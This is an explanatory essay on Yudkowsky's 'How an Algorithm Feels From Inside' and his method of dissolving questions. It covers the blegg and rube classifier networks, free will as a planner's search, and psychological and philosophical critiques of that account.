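# Yudkowsky's "How an Algorithm Feels From Inside" and its use in deconfusion research

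## What does the essay argue about the falling tree?

*How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. He published it on 11 February 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning where he was then posting almost daily. It is the tenth post in a series that, according to LessWrong Wiki's *A Human's Guide to Words*, deals with the use and abuse of words and with how human brains seem to process definitions. A month later, Yudkowsky turned the essay's argument into a general method for making certain philosophical questions go away. Much later, MIRI took up research it called "deconfusion", which aims to let people think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. The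 two look alike, but it takes some evidence to settle how much the method influenced the research. The essay's argument starts from the old riddle about a falling tree.

Yudkowsky recalls watching people argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is near enough to hear it. He stresses that none of them had in mind George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that things exist only if someone perceives them. One side said that the tree makes a sound like any other falling tree, and the other asked how there could be a sound that nobody hears. The usual diagnosis is that they are arguing over the definition of "sound". The first side means vibrations in the air, which the tree plainly produces, while the second means an experience in somebody's head, which it plainly does not.

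Yudkowsky thinks this diagnosis is essentially correct, and he starts from it to ask why anyone would have the quarrel. He borrows an idea from the "heuristics and biases" school of psychology associated with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose researchers study mistakes because they often reveal more about thinking than correct answers do. If quarrelling over the tree is a mistake, he asks, "what kind of mind design corresponds to that error?"

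The next post in the series, *Disputing Definitions*, shows more clearly why the usual diagnosis is incomplete. Yudkowsky invents two characters, Albert and Barry, who agree about practically everything that happens in the forest but still end up trading insults and then dictionary entries. Merriam-Webster lists both senses of "sound", so it doesn't settle the argument. A time traveller then visits them fifteen minutes before the quarrel and asks how they would like to define the word. Albert doesn't see why it would matter, and Barry suggests flipping a coin. If they cared about the definition itself, they would presumably have cared then. The dialogue is fictional and proves nothing, but most readers have probably heard a similar argument.

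### Bleggs and rubes

Yudkowsky's explanation uses a simpler example than sound, taken from *Disguised Queries*, two posts earlier. A factory worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for blue egg-shaped objects called "bleggs" and one for red cubes called "rubes". Bleggs also turn out to be furred, slightly flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and a little translucent. Then a purple egg comes down the belt, furred and flexible. Although bleggs were originally defined as blue, the worker thinks of it as an oddly coloured blegg, and the supervisor agrees.

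The supervisor later explains that the factory sorts the objects because bleggs contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, both of which are useful. But only about 98% of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium, so "blegg" doesn't simply mean an object with vanadium inside. The vanadium figure is 95% for purple bleggs and 92% for hard ones. Nearly all bleggs also glow faintly in the dark, and the ones with palladium glow about as often as the others.

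Suppose a worker finds a blue egg containing palladium and asks whether it is a blegg. To choose its bin, the worker should treat it as a rube, but to guess whether it will glow when the lights go off, the worker should treat it as a blegg. Yudkowsky calls the worker's question a "disguised query", a question about category membership that stands in for a practical question, which can vary from one occasion to another. He thinks many real arguments work this way. Someone who insists that atheism is a religion probably means that atheists reason no better than believers, or that atheism is no less likely to lead to violence, and a dictionary couldn't settle either claim.

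The essay on the tree supposes that the worker has checked everything: the object is blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible, opaque and glowing, with palladium inside. The worker knows which bin it goes in and has nothing left to guess, so "is it a blegg?" no longer stands in for a practical question. A person may still feel an urge to keep arguing about whether it is *really* a blegg.

### Two networks

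Yudkowsky explains that urge with two diagrams from *Neural Categories*, the post in between. Each shows a simple neural network, a set of units that pass activation to one another along weighted links. Each network predicts an object's unseen features from the ones seen. He keeps only five features: colour, shape, texture, luminance (whether the object glows) and interior.

Network 1 links every feature directly to every other. It learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the link between two units when they are often active together. After the network has seen many bleggs, the units for "blue" and "furred" activate each other. If it is then shown a reddish-purple furred egg, activation spreads back and forth between the units until "glows" and "contains vanadium" are both strongly active. The category exists only as a pattern of activation that the network tends to settle into, with no unit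 that stands for "blegg".

Network 2 has a sixth unit in the middle, and each feature links only to that unit. Activation flows in from the observed features and back out to the rest, so the network reaches an answer in one pass. Network 1 may take a long time to settle, or may never settle. It can also count the same evidence twice, since a higher probability that the object glows raises the probability that it contains vanadium, which raises the first probability again. For N features, Network 1 needs N(N − 1)/2 links and Network 2 needs N. The difference is small with five features (10 links against 5) but large with a hundred (4,950 against 100).

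Network 1's extra links let it store some patterns that Network 2 cannot easily store. For example, if red objects never glow but red furred objects are like bleggs in every other way, Network 1 can store this with a strong negative link between colour and luminance. (Either network would need more units for some patterns, such as if blue and egg-shaped each suggested vanadium separately but together always meant palladium.) Yudkowsky does not think Network 2 loses much by this, because one rarely meets an animal halfway between a cat and a dog. He says that neither network is biologically realistic, and he is only guessing that the brain is closer to Network 2.

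Once someone has observed all five features, the value of every unit in Network 1 is known. Network 2 has one more unit, which doesn't correspond to any test on the object. Yudkowsky proposes that this extra unit produces the question "But is it really a blegg?", which is how the network's structure feels to a brain that runs it.

### The central unit in numbers

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see what the central unit does. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from Yudkowsky, although the method does. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, pointed out that Network 2 with the right kind of units is mathematically the same thing as Naive Bayes, a way of classifying that treats features as independent of one another once the category is given. His example is the category "human". People with a missing finger are no more likely than anyone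 else to go about naked, so once one knows that something is human, its finger count says nothing about its clothes. The assumption is usually a bit false, hence "naive", but it makes the sums easy. MIT course notes on the subject give the rule, which for two observed features comes to this:

P(blegg | features) ∝ P(blegg) × P(feature 1 | blegg) × P(feature 2 | blegg)

Each additional feature adds another factor to the product, which is then compared with the same product for rubes. Suppose bleggs and rubes are equally common, and each of the five blegg features appears in 98% of bleggs and 2% of rubes. Each blegg-like feature then multiplies the odds in favour of "blegg" by 49 (98 divided by 2), and each rube-like feature divides them by 49.

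A blue egg has two blegg-like features, so the odds are 49 × 49, or 2,401 to 1, that it is a blegg. It almost certainly is one, and the chance of palladium inside is about 2%. If a scan then finds palladium, the odds fall to 49 to 1, or 98%. The chance that the object glows is now 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 96%, down only slightly from about 98% before the scan. Treating the object as a blegg is therefore still useful for predicting whether it glows.

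Then the lights go off, the object glows, and the worker touches it and confirms that it has fur. The odds are now 117,649 to 1 in favour of "blegg", but this number is no longer useful because the worker has already observed every feature it could have helped predict.

Suppose the category "sound" has two features of equal weight, vibrations in the air and an experience in a hearer, which nearly always occur together. When a tree falls in an empty forest, the vibrations multiply the odds of "sound" by 49 and the missing experience divides them by 49, so the probability of "sound" is exactly 50%.

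### Does anything still vary?

One step in the essay looks wrong given this arithmetic. Yudkowsky writes that the central unit's activation "can still vary" after someone has observed every feature around it, but if the weights are fixed, those features determine the activation. For the blue, furred, glowing egg with palladium, the odds are 117,649 to 1. A unit that is all but certain is an odd explanation for a nagging open question.

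Conflicting features solve part of this problem. A unit at 50% is midway between the two answers, which matches the tree fairly well. The match is worse for the palladium egg, Yudkowsky's main example, because four of its features point one way and only one points the other. The egg would reach 50% only if its interior counted as much as the other four features combined. That weighting is possible for somebody who only cares about ore, but the essay does not require it.

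A value of 50% is still a definite value, so why should it feel like ignorance? One possible answer, which Yudkowsky does not spell out, is that in Naive Bayes a 50% on the central unit has the same form as a 50% on a feature that nobody has checked yet. Checking the feature moves its value to 0 or 100%, but no observation ever does this for the central unit. If "can still vary" means that no observation directly fixes the unit's value, the sentence is true, and it also covers the confident cases.

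Different weights in different people explain why they quarrel. Suppose Albert gives vibrations a factor of 49 and experience a factor of 7, and Barry does the reverse. Albert ends up at 7 to 1 in favour of a sound and Barry at 7 to 1 against, though they agree about what happened in the forest. This fits *Disputing Definitions* well, where Yudkowsky describes the two men's "sound"-detectors as firing or staying silent. It does not explain why one person alone would be puzzled, unless that person's weights shift from moment to moment, say when thinking first of microphones and then of ears. That seems plausible, but it is an addition to the essay's account.

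So the argument holds in a somewhat weaker form. The central unit's value depends on the features and the weights, and further inspection of the object will not show what the weights ought to be. The diagram cannot show why such a value should *feel* like a question, and Yudkowsky more or less asserts that it does.

Yudkowsky also needs the list of features to be complete. A reader commenting under *Neural Categories* pointed out that features usually cluster for a reason. Perhaps one physical process makes bleggs and another makes rubes. In that case, "is it really a blegg?" could mean "which process made this one?", which has an answer. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by stipulating that the worker in his factory has observed everything there is to ask about.

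### Pluto, and the view from inside

Real cases come with no such stipulation. Yudkowsky's example is Pluto, which the International Astronomical Union had reclassified as a dwarf planet in 2006. He writes that astronomers know Pluto's orbit, shape and mass, yet people can still ask whether it is a planet. Some people said this was only a fight over definitions. Yudkowsky thinks even that is a Network 2 answer, because anyone who says "it depends on how you define 'planet'" has accepted that there is a central unit and is arguing about how to wire it up. A mind with the structure of Network 1 would not appeal to a definition. Once it knew the orbit, shape and mass, it would feel as if there were no question left.

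Astronomers could fairly reply that they did have something to decide, because they had found other large bodies beyond Neptune and needed a naming scheme that could cope with them. The definition they adopted also depends partly on whether a body has cleared other objects out of its neighbourhood, which is not on Yudkowsky's list of known facts. Neither point weakens his argument much. Clearing the neighbourhood would be one more feature in Network 1, and choosing a naming scheme is the sort of practical question that "is it a planet?" can stand in for. But the need to choose one does make the dispute over Pluto less empty than the one over the tree.

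The essay's title refers to the difference between looking at a diagram of Network 2 and being a brain that works that way. People don't wonder whether their central unit should fire, because they can't observe their own wiring through introspection. Someone who looks at a green cup attributes the green to the cup rather than to the picture in their visual cortex. On Yudkowsky's account, judgements about categories arrive in the same way, so it just seems that the tree either makes a sound or does not.

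He then generalizes from trees and planets to intuitions of all kinds. He uses "intuition" to mean the output of a cognitive algorithm, the step-by-step process by which a mind turns inputs into a judgement or a feeling. People experience that output as a plain fact about the world. He suspects that they cling to their intuitions mostly because they do not notice that an algorithm is involved, and only partly because they trust it. This makes it hard to convince them that the algorithm has gone wrong, because they believe what they seem to perceive directly over any explanation.

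One of the first commenters on the post agreed about the flaw but doubted that the point was new. Sayings such as "in name only", "a rose by any other name" and "if it walks like a duck" have long warned people against confusing labels with things, and none of them required a theory of neurons. This seems right, and it limits Yudkowsky's credit to explaining why people who know these sayings still argue about the falling tree. That explanation is only as good as his guess about how minds sort things.

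## How does explaining a confusion make a question go away?

On 8 March 2008 Yudkowsky came back to the falling tree in *Dissolving the Question* and pointed out that he had never answered the riddle. He had not defended "yes" or "no". Instead he had described a way of processing words that would lead people to quarrel over it, and he hoped that readers who followed the description would have no question left. He calls this "dissolving" a question. The method comes to roughly five steps:

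1. Notice the confusion, however slight it is and however foolish the other side looks.
2. Stop trying to decide between yes and no.
3. Ask what kind of cognitive algorithm would make people have this dispute.
4. Break that algorithm into parts that are not confusing in themselves, until it is possible to walk through them and say how each intuition arises.
5. Check whether any sense of an open question remains, and carry on if it does.

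Yudkowsky contrasts this with what philosophers usually do about free will. Some argue that we have it, and others that we don't. Some suspect that the dispute is about words, so they define "free will" precisely and ask again. Still others argue that the idea contradicts itself, or that it is meaningless because it has no testable consequences. Yudkowsky thinks such a proof can be correct, as it is in the dispute about the tree, where both sides expect the same observations. But people who hear a proof that they have no free will still feel that they have it, and the proof does not explain why.

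Yudkowsky's standard for dissolving a question is higher than people sometimes assume. The 2021 version of the *Dissolving the Question* tag page on LessWrong, the forum to which his posts later moved, defines dissolving as satisfying all the curiosity around a question without answering it. Its example is whether a tree that falls with no one around makes a sound, and it recommends separating the two senses of "sound". The usual diagnosis also stops there, which Yudkowsky thought was too early.

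### That, why and how

Yudkowsky separates showing *that* people are confused, saying *why* they might be, and showing *how* their minds produce the confusion. In the argument over whether a falling tree makes a sound, someone could prove that neither side expects to observe anything different, which shows only that the argument is a mistake. To explain why people make the mistake, the same person might guess that our ancestors lost status when they conceded that an argument was meaningless, so people now have an instinct to argue about words. Yudkowsky's second network, with its central unit that no observation directly sets, is an attempt to show how the mind produces the mistake.

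Yudkowsky's example of a bad explanation for the belief in free will is that hunter-gatherers who held it were more optimistic and so had more children. He calls this "completely bogus". Even if it were true, it would treat the illusion as a brute fact without explaining what produces it. It would also apply equally well to a belief in good luck or kindly ancestors, so it can't explain why people believe in free will in particular.

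Explaining how the brain produces a confused idea is much harder than refuting the idea, and Yudkowsky thinks people should feel free to admit that they haven't managed it. Someone can reasonably say that they can prove a claim false but still can't draw a flowchart of how the brain makes the mistake. Yudkowsky guesses that at least 20% of a skilled rationalist's practical success comes from not stopping too early, though he gives no basis for the number.

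### The free will homework

He ends the post by assigning readers homework, which is to explain what kind of cognitive algorithm, as felt from the inside, would generate the debate about free will. They may not argue about whether free will exists or is compatible with determinism, argue that the question makes no sense, or give an evolutionary explanation. He wants a "stack trace", a programmer's term for a record of which routines were running at a given moment and which had called which.

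One reader suggested that people can model the causes of events around them but not the mechanism that makes their own choices, so those choices seem to have no cause. The same reader then objected that if this were the whole explanation, people would believe that only they have free will, which isn't what most people think. Another reader pointed out that people can't predict leaves in the wind either, yet rarely credit leaves with free will. Both objections are useful because they test what the proposed algorithm predicts.

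Yudkowsky gave part of his answer on 14 June 2008, in *Possibility and Could-ness*. He asks what "could" means in "I could have decided not to rescue that toddler", and he rules out any answer that uses "can", "possible", "choose" or similar words. He draws his answer from simple planners, which were among the earliest AI programs. One kind of planner starts with the current state and builds up a collection of states it has found a way to reach. If San Francisco is reachable from San Jose, and Berkeley from San Francisco, then Berkeley is reachable too. The planner has to treat its basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky proposes that human brains do something similar by instinct, and that the label "reachable" feels like "I could do that".

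A deterministic chess program "could" play a move that it never will, in the sense that the move is an option in its search. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game. A simple program lists them, works out where each would lead, scores the results and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose that advancing the king's pawn scores highest and advancing a knight's pawn scores badly. The program will advance the king's pawn every time it runs from that position with the same settings, but it still has to list and score the knight's pawn move to find out that the king's pawn move is better. Moving a rook through one of its own pawns is illegal, so that move never gets onto the list and isn't something the program "could" play in this sense.

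A planner also needs a label for states it has ruled out. Yudkowsky's example is a puzzle about covering boards with dominoes. He colours the squares so that every domino must cover one grey square and one yellow. Dominoes then can't cover a board with unequal numbers of each colour, so it makes sense to stop trying. People who hear that the world is deterministic take it to mean that every action but one is impossible in the same way, which clashes with their sense of having several options. Yudkowsky sees no real conflict, because even if physics allows only one outcome, a planner has to compare several to arrive at it.

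John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had already worked out much the same idea in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005). His rule for an agent with two available actions, a1 and a2, in a situation s is roughly this:

Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the agent prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and otherwise a2

McCarthy writes Result(a, s) for the situation that an agent expects after doing action a in situation s. In his example, "greedy John" would have $2 million after one action and $1 million after the other, and he prefers more money. A theory that describes only the result of each action allows both futures. Adding the rule that John chooses the action whose result he prefers leaves only the future in which he takes the $2 million. McCarthy thinks people feel they have free will partly because they can introspect on the stage at which they have identified their options.

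McCarthy also noticed that behaviour alone doesn't show whether a program chooses in this way. Ken Thompson built chess programs for endings with five or fewer pieces that simply look up the right move in a table. This makes one of Yudkowsky's claims a little too strong. He says that nobody can write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can output, but Thompson's programs more or less do that. (The searching had to happen earlier, to fill in the table.)

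### What the planner leaves out

Yudkowsky advises people to say "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". He says that a man who would never kill himself "could" jump off a cliff, although it is physically impossible that he will. Philosophers know this move well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Hume and later A. J. Ayer analysed "she could have done otherwise" as "she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to", and the analysis "failed decisively". In the counterexample, a girl called Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but it seems wrong to say that she could have.

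How serious this problem is for Yudkowsky depends on whether he is explaining the feeling that we could do something or our use of the word "could". He wants to explain where the feeling comes from, and if Danielle doesn't know about her condition, she may well feel that she could pick up either puppy, as the planner predicts. But the planner doesn't predict that other people will stop saying she "could" once they hear about her condition, and that intuition needs explaining too. McCarthy mentions that people sometimes say "I could do that, but I really can't", which suggests that more than one label is involved. The planner is probably a good account of how it feels to deliberate, but only part of an account of the word "could".

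Determinism seems to threaten free will in another way, because the causes of everything people do go back to before they were born. Yudkowsky took up this worry the next day in *The Ultimate Source*. The planner also doesn't explain why running a search should feel like anything at all, and this gap matters more when the question is about consciousness.

Moral responsibility is a bigger omission. McCarthy leaves out praise and blame on purpose because he considers them advanced notions that need more structure. Yudkowsky had discussed responsibility the day before his post on "could", in *Causality and Moral Responsibility*, where he imagines two slightly different versions of a man, John, outside a burning orphanage. Both agonize, then one runs away and the other carries out a toddler. Yudkowsky doesn't see why it should matter whether physics determined John's choice, or even whether an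 alien built him to make it. He compares John to a calculator, which really does add even though somebody designed it to.

He may be right, but he is answering the question of whether people in a deterministic world are responsible. His own method requires an algorithm that would produce the feeling that somebody deserves blame, and he doesn't give one. One reader could find no reason in the post why anybody should be "duty-bound" to choose well. Another pointed out that even philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism tend to treat implanted or manipulated choices as a separate case.

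### Is obesity a disease?

Scott Alexander, a blogger who later became a psychiatrist, applied the method to a more practical dispute in *Diseased thinking* (2010). In his example, a woman named Sandy is very overweight. Her husband tells her to stop eating like a pig, while her doctor says obesity is mostly genetic and recommends a diet pill and a surgical consultation. The husband and the doctor seem to disagree about whether obesity is really a disease.

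Alexander lists six features that people expect of a disease. It has a biological cause, it is involuntary, it is rare, it is unpleasant, it clearly separates those who have it from those who don't, and doctors treat it with things such as chemicals and radiation. Cancer has all six. Obesity arguably has the biological cause, the unpleasantness and the medical treatment, but the other three are hard to argue for. Once everyone agrees on this, Alexander thinks there is no further fact about whether obesity is "really" a disease, just as there is none about whether Pluto is really a planet.

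People keep arguing over whether a condition is a disease because they use the word to decide who deserves sympathy and who may seek medical treatment. Alexander tries to settle both questions without the word. He proposes condemning people for a condition only if doing so reduces it enough to justify the hurt feelings. Shouting at a lazy person might get some work done, but it won't shrink a cancer patient's tumour. He also sees no reason to refuse people an effective drug because their problem looks like a character flaw. To critics who say that an easy cure stops people from learning personal responsibility, he replies that the same reasoning would support addicting schoolchildren to heroin so that they could learn responsibility by quitting.

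This is a much better use of the method than just saying that "disease" is a fuzzy category. Researchers could find out whether condemning obese people makes obesity rarer, and Alexander allows that the answer may differ from person to person. The weak point is his rule about sympathy, which depends on judging blame only by its consequences, a philosophy he admits most people would reject. Someone who thinks people can deserve blame regardless of its effects will still want to know whether Sandy's weight is her fault, so for that reader Alexander has replaced a question about disease with one about free will.

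### Slogans

Other uses of the method are much shallower. In *How some algorithms feel from inside*, a LessWrong user lists applications of the phrase, such as "Free will is how an action-chooser feels from inside" and "Self esteem is how a status calculation feels from inside". Readers added dozens more. They variously described depression as how a major re-evaluation of strategy, a strategy of caution, or broken hardware feels, and one suggested that obsessive-compulsive disorder is how a sorting algorithm feels. Another complained that some of these "seem more like metaphors". *Categorisation and Concepts*, an Alignment Forum page, quotes a joke that people can get a reputation for originality by pasting Yudkowsky's essay into different arguments and changing a few words.

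LessWrong's wiki warns that saying "An algorithm does it!" might as well be magic, and that dissolving a problem requires going through the steps in detail. The slogan about free will meets this standard fairly well, because it is shorthand for the explanation of the planner. The slogan about self-esteem comes with no explanation of what the calculation takes as input or why its result should feel like personal worth. Slogans can still be a starting point. When someone asked why re-evaluating a strategy would ever lead to suicide, the reader who proposed the self-esteem slogan suggested that suicide might free up resources for more successful relatives. This predicts that people without relatives would die by suicide less often. A quick search found no support for that, and the reader became less confident in the idea.

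### Knowing when to stop

A slogan can make people feel that they have explained something, so the method needs a way to tell when to stop. Yudkowsky's rule is that when you are done, you will know it, so any leftover dissatisfaction, or any suspicion that you lost to a fast talker, means that the question is still there. The rule does not work in reverse, because people may believe they are done when all they have is "a mere triumphant refutation of a mistake".

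Robin Hanson, an economist who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, objected in the comments. He argued that if people can mistakenly feel they are done, then someone who really is done should realize that their own feeling might be mistaken, and so won't know they are done. Yudkowsky replied that people who are awake know they are awake, even though dreamers don't know they are dreaming, and he offered to bet with anyone who claimed otherwise.

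The reply answers the objection as Hanson put it. A feeling that sometimes misleads people can still be good evidence, depending on how often it occurs when it shouldn't. Suppose, for illustration, that someone dissolves one in ten of the questions they attempt and always feels done when they succeed. If they also feel done after 1% of their failures, they are right about 92% of the time when they feel done, but if that rate is 20%, they are right only about 36% of the time.

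Being awake is probably like the 1% case, because everyone has woken from thousands of dreams and has a rough idea of how dreaming differs from being awake. People don't get such regular practice at recognizing bad explanations, and Yudkowsky says that a crushing refutation of free will feels very satisfying, which suggests that false alarms are common. The other half of his rule is also doubtful, since a correct explanation can feel unsatisfying just because it is unfamiliar. This may have happened when physicists first said that light was an electromagnetic wave.

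A later reader had a better way to tell dreams from waking life: they held their nose and tried to breathe, which had always been possible in dreams and never when they were awake. In the homework on free will, a reader used a similar test, one that did not depend on whether a theory felt finished. They checked a promising theory against what people believe about each other's free will and found that it failed.

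## Is the explanation true, and where does it fail?

Yudkowsky's account of the falling tree is true only if real minds work at least roughly like his second network, in which a central unit stands for the category. He guessed that they do and reported no experiment. Psychologists' experiments on closely related questions support him only in part.

### Thinking through one category

Network 2 passes every prediction through the category. Gregory Murphy, Brian Ross and their colleagues studied what people do when they aren't sure which category applies. In *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction*, Zhu and Murphy (2013) describe experiments in which American students looked at displays of categories and then made a prediction about an object. The object had about a 65% chance of being in one category and a 35% chance of being in another. Only about 25% took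 both categories into account.

Suppose a feature occurs in 90% of the likelier category and 10% of the other. Someone who considers both categories should put the chance of the feature at 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 10%, or 62%. Someone who considers only the likelier category will say 90%.

The researchers found the same habit with stories. In one, Betty, a hospital patient with poor eyesight, sees a figure in white who is probably the nurse. Some participants read that the figure might instead be an orderly, and others that it might be her doctor. An orderly is more likely than a doctor to bring clean sheets and less likely to answer a question about medication, so the two groups should have made different predictions, but under most conditions they didn't. Murphy, Chen and Ross (2012), in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, ran five more experiments with simple artificial categories. Most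 people again relied on the most likely category, though a minority consistently combined several.

These results suggest that people reason through categories, as Yudkowsky's explanation requires. They fit the Naive Bayes version of Network 2 less well, because a central unit at 65% would pass on a mixture of the two predictions. The materials used in the experiments may explain part of the mismatch. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari*, Elizaveta Konovalova and Gaël Le Mens noticed in 2017 that all the earlier experiments on inferring missing features had broken the independence assumption behind Naive Bayes, so they ran four experiments in which it held. Participants learned about mice and rats with different levels of two invented hormones, then saw an animal's level of one hormone and guessed the other. When the animal could have been either species,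 people guessed a level close to 55 or 75, the values associated with the two species, rather than something in between. How often they chose each value depended on how likely each species was.

People seem to choose a category with a probability that roughly matches the evidence for it, and then reason as if they were sure. A central unit that switches fully to one side would produce this behavior, and would explain why Albert and Barry, the two men arguing over the tree, each feel certain. It explains less well why one person would keep wondering.

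The habit also has exceptions. In an experiment with 31 students, Zhu and Murphy found that people stop ignoring the less likely category when it is frightening. In one story, a doctor thinks a patient's sore throat is a minor infection but mentions a small chance of either a cold or throat cancer. Across the ten stories they analysed, a dangerous alternative raised the predictions that went with it by about 10 percentage points, while a harmless one raised them by about 3, which could easily be chance. When Chen, Ross and Murphy had people predict an object's motion by trying to catch it, people combined categories much as a Bayesian model would. The mental processes that guide movement may therefore be closer to Naive Bayes than those used to answer questions.

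In some theories, the mind sorts a new object by comparing it with remembered examples, so it needs no central unit for "blegg". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes evidence that people do remember particular examples, since they tend to be more accurate at recognizing items they have already seen than at recognizing an unseen prototype, the typical pattern from which the items were made.

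The "hub-and-spoke" theory in neuroscience looks more like Yudkowsky's diagram. It is a theory of semantic memory, which is memory for general knowledge. In it, brain areas that deal with colour, shape, sound and so on all connect to a hub in the anterior temporal lobes, near the front of each side of the brain. Much of the evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that damages this region. Patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, whether they see a picture of a duck, hear it quack or hear its name. The theory supports a central meeting point for features, but not a separate unit for each category. One hub serves every concept, and in computer models of the theory, a concept is a pattern across many of the hub's units.

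### Real triangles and hidden essences

None of these experiments tests the leftover feeling, because participants always had something left to predict, whereas Yudkowsky's worker has observed everything and still wonders. A finding about triangles comes closer, because a figure only needs three straight sides to be a triangle, and anyone can see whether it has them. Yet the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people are much more likely to deny that a figure is a "real" triangle if its sides have different lengths, and even to insist that its angles don't add up to 180 degrees. Whether people call a figure "real" seems to depend on how typical it is, much as a central unit's response would. But some of these people are also wrong about geometry, so they may think they are reporting a fact about the figure.

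A more direct test would be to teach two groups about bleggs and rubes, but give the category names to only one. The experimenter would then reveal every feature of an odd object, say that nothing else about it differs, and ask whether anything remains to be found out. If Yudkowsky is right, the group that learned the names should more often feel that something remains.

Research on hidden essences suggests another source for the feeling. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) note that people expect members of a natural kind, such as tigers or gold, to share important hidden properties, including internal organs and genetic structure. They tested whether young children do too. In one comparison, described in *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences* (2018), children had to infer what was true of a swallow from either a flamingo or a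 bat. They relied on the flamingo, the other bird, although the bat looked more like a swallow.

If people believe that bleggs have an essence, then "is it really a blegg?" is an ordinary question about a feature nobody has checked. This would explain, better than the central unit does, why people keep asking it even when the visible evidence is overwhelming. Essences don't explain the dispute about the falling tree, since presumably few people think that sounds have something like internal organs. One entry in *How some algorithms feel from inside* reverses the explanation: "Believing in essences is how a classifier feels from inside". On that view, the central unit comes first and people invent an essence to account for it. The experiments with children can't show whether the central unit or the belief in essences comes first.

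They may not even show that children reason through categories. The psychologists Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher argued that a spoken label such as "bird" may work as one more perceptible feature, so that two animals with the same label simply seem more alike. That would fit Network 1 with an extra unit for the word. We could check that unit separately by asking what people call the thing.

### Explained, or explained away?

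Even if Yudkowsky is right about how the mind produces a question, the question may still have an answer, as he knew. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Righting a Wrong Question*, recommends replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" The second question must have an answer, because the belief exists and something caused it. But that answer may show that the belief is true. For example, he believes he is wearing socks because light bounces off them into his eyes and his visual cortex turns the signal into the sight of socks, so the explanation includes real socks. When a traveller sees a mirage in the desert, hot air and bent light explain why he sees a lake without there being one.

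Yudkowsky finds "I believe in free will because I have it" too quick an explanation. He wants to know where in the brain the free-will sensor is and how it works. One reader replied that his story about the socks had skipped its hardest step, which is how a brain recognizes socks that are rotated, blurred or full of holes. The complaint is fair, and it matters for free will because nobody doubted that the socks were there on account of the missing step. A gap in the explanation of how a belief forms is therefore weak evidence that the belief is false.

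An explanation that leaves out the thing someone believes in doesn't necessarily debunk the belief either. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, David Chalmers (2018) points out that a neuroscientist could describe the brain processes behind someone's belief in a table without mentioning the table, and that those processes could also occur in a hallucination. The belief is still well founded if a table in fact causes it. To debunk a belief, an explanation has to show that the thing believed in plays no part in causing the belief, and that none of the processes in the explanation make up that thing under another name.

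Yudkowsky's explanation of free will, in which a planner searches through possible actions and labels some as reachable, doesn't meet the second condition on its own. People who accept every step of it can still disagree about whether free will is real, because the answer depends on what "free will" has to mean. They can conclude that it is real if they think it consists of choosing by such a search, or that it is an illusion if they think it requires being the ultimate origin of one's choices. The explanation may remove the puzzlement in either case.

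Yudkowsky's list of replacement questions also includes "Why do I think reality exists?" Explaining this belief can't show that it is false, as it did with the mirage, because whatever caused the belief is already part of reality. Readers on LessWrong have raised this objection. Someone might persuade them that they live in a computer simulation, but not that nothing exists. Explaining the belief therefore does little to answer the original question of why reality exists.

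In *Wrong Questions* Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know the answer to "Why does anything exist at all?" He guesses that, like other seemingly unanswerable questions, it will go away once he understands how his own mental algorithms mislead him. He may be right, but the falling tree is a poor precedent. The people arguing over it already agreed about everything that happened in the forest, whereas nobody asking why anything exists has a complete set of facts to agree on.

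### Does an algorithm feel like anything?

Consciousness is the hardest case. One reader of *Righting a Wrong Question* tried asking why they thought they were experiencing something, and could only answer that they actually were, and that this was "the plainest fact of all". The reader suspected some deep confusion but couldn't find it.

Yudkowsky's title seems to assume that an algorithm feels like something from the inside, which is what needs explaining. Defenders reply that the essay is about one particular intuition, that a question is still open, and was never meant to settle which physical systems have experiences. This reply works for the essay's example, the argument over whether a falling tree makes a sound. Yudkowsky could replace "it feels like there's a leftover question" with "people go on asking", and his explanation of that argument would lose almost nothing. The same change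 doesn't help anyone who uses the title to explain consciousness, because the feeling is what they are trying to explain.

Chalmers has set out a related project more carefully. He calls the problem of how and why brain processes produce experience the "hard problem". The "meta-problem" is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. They say, for example, that they can't see how consciousness could be physical, or that explaining behaviour doesn't explain experience. Such statements are behaviour, so a neural or computational mechanism should be able to explain them, which is the kind of explanation Yudkowsky's method requires.

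Chalmers sets out an argument that a solution would show consciousness to be an illusion. If a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness doesn't depend on consciousness, and if beliefs with that kind of explanation aren't justified, then our beliefs about consciousness aren't justified. He replies that experience might be part of the beliefs themselves, so that a full explanation of them would have to include it. People might also be justified by direct acquaintance with their own experience, whatever the causes of their beliefs. And, as with the tables, an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness may still describe processes in which it plays a part.

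Chalmers admits that some discomfort remains. If the brain's structure would make people talk about consciousness whether or not they had it, they seem lucky to be right. He cites a 2008 text by Yudkowsky as one source of this argument from coincidence.

Illusionists, who hold that consciousness is or involves an illusion created by introspection, draw a stronger conclusion. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what could justify continued confidence in consciousness once all our intuitions about it have been explained away. He thinks an answer would need extravagant metaphysics, such as a non-physical soul-like substance, so it is simpler to conclude that nothing else needs explaining. Chalmers agrees that illusionists must go this far to dissolve the hard problem. If they say only that consciousness exists but isn't what it seems, they still have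 to explain why there is "something it is like" to be a person, so they have to deny that there is.

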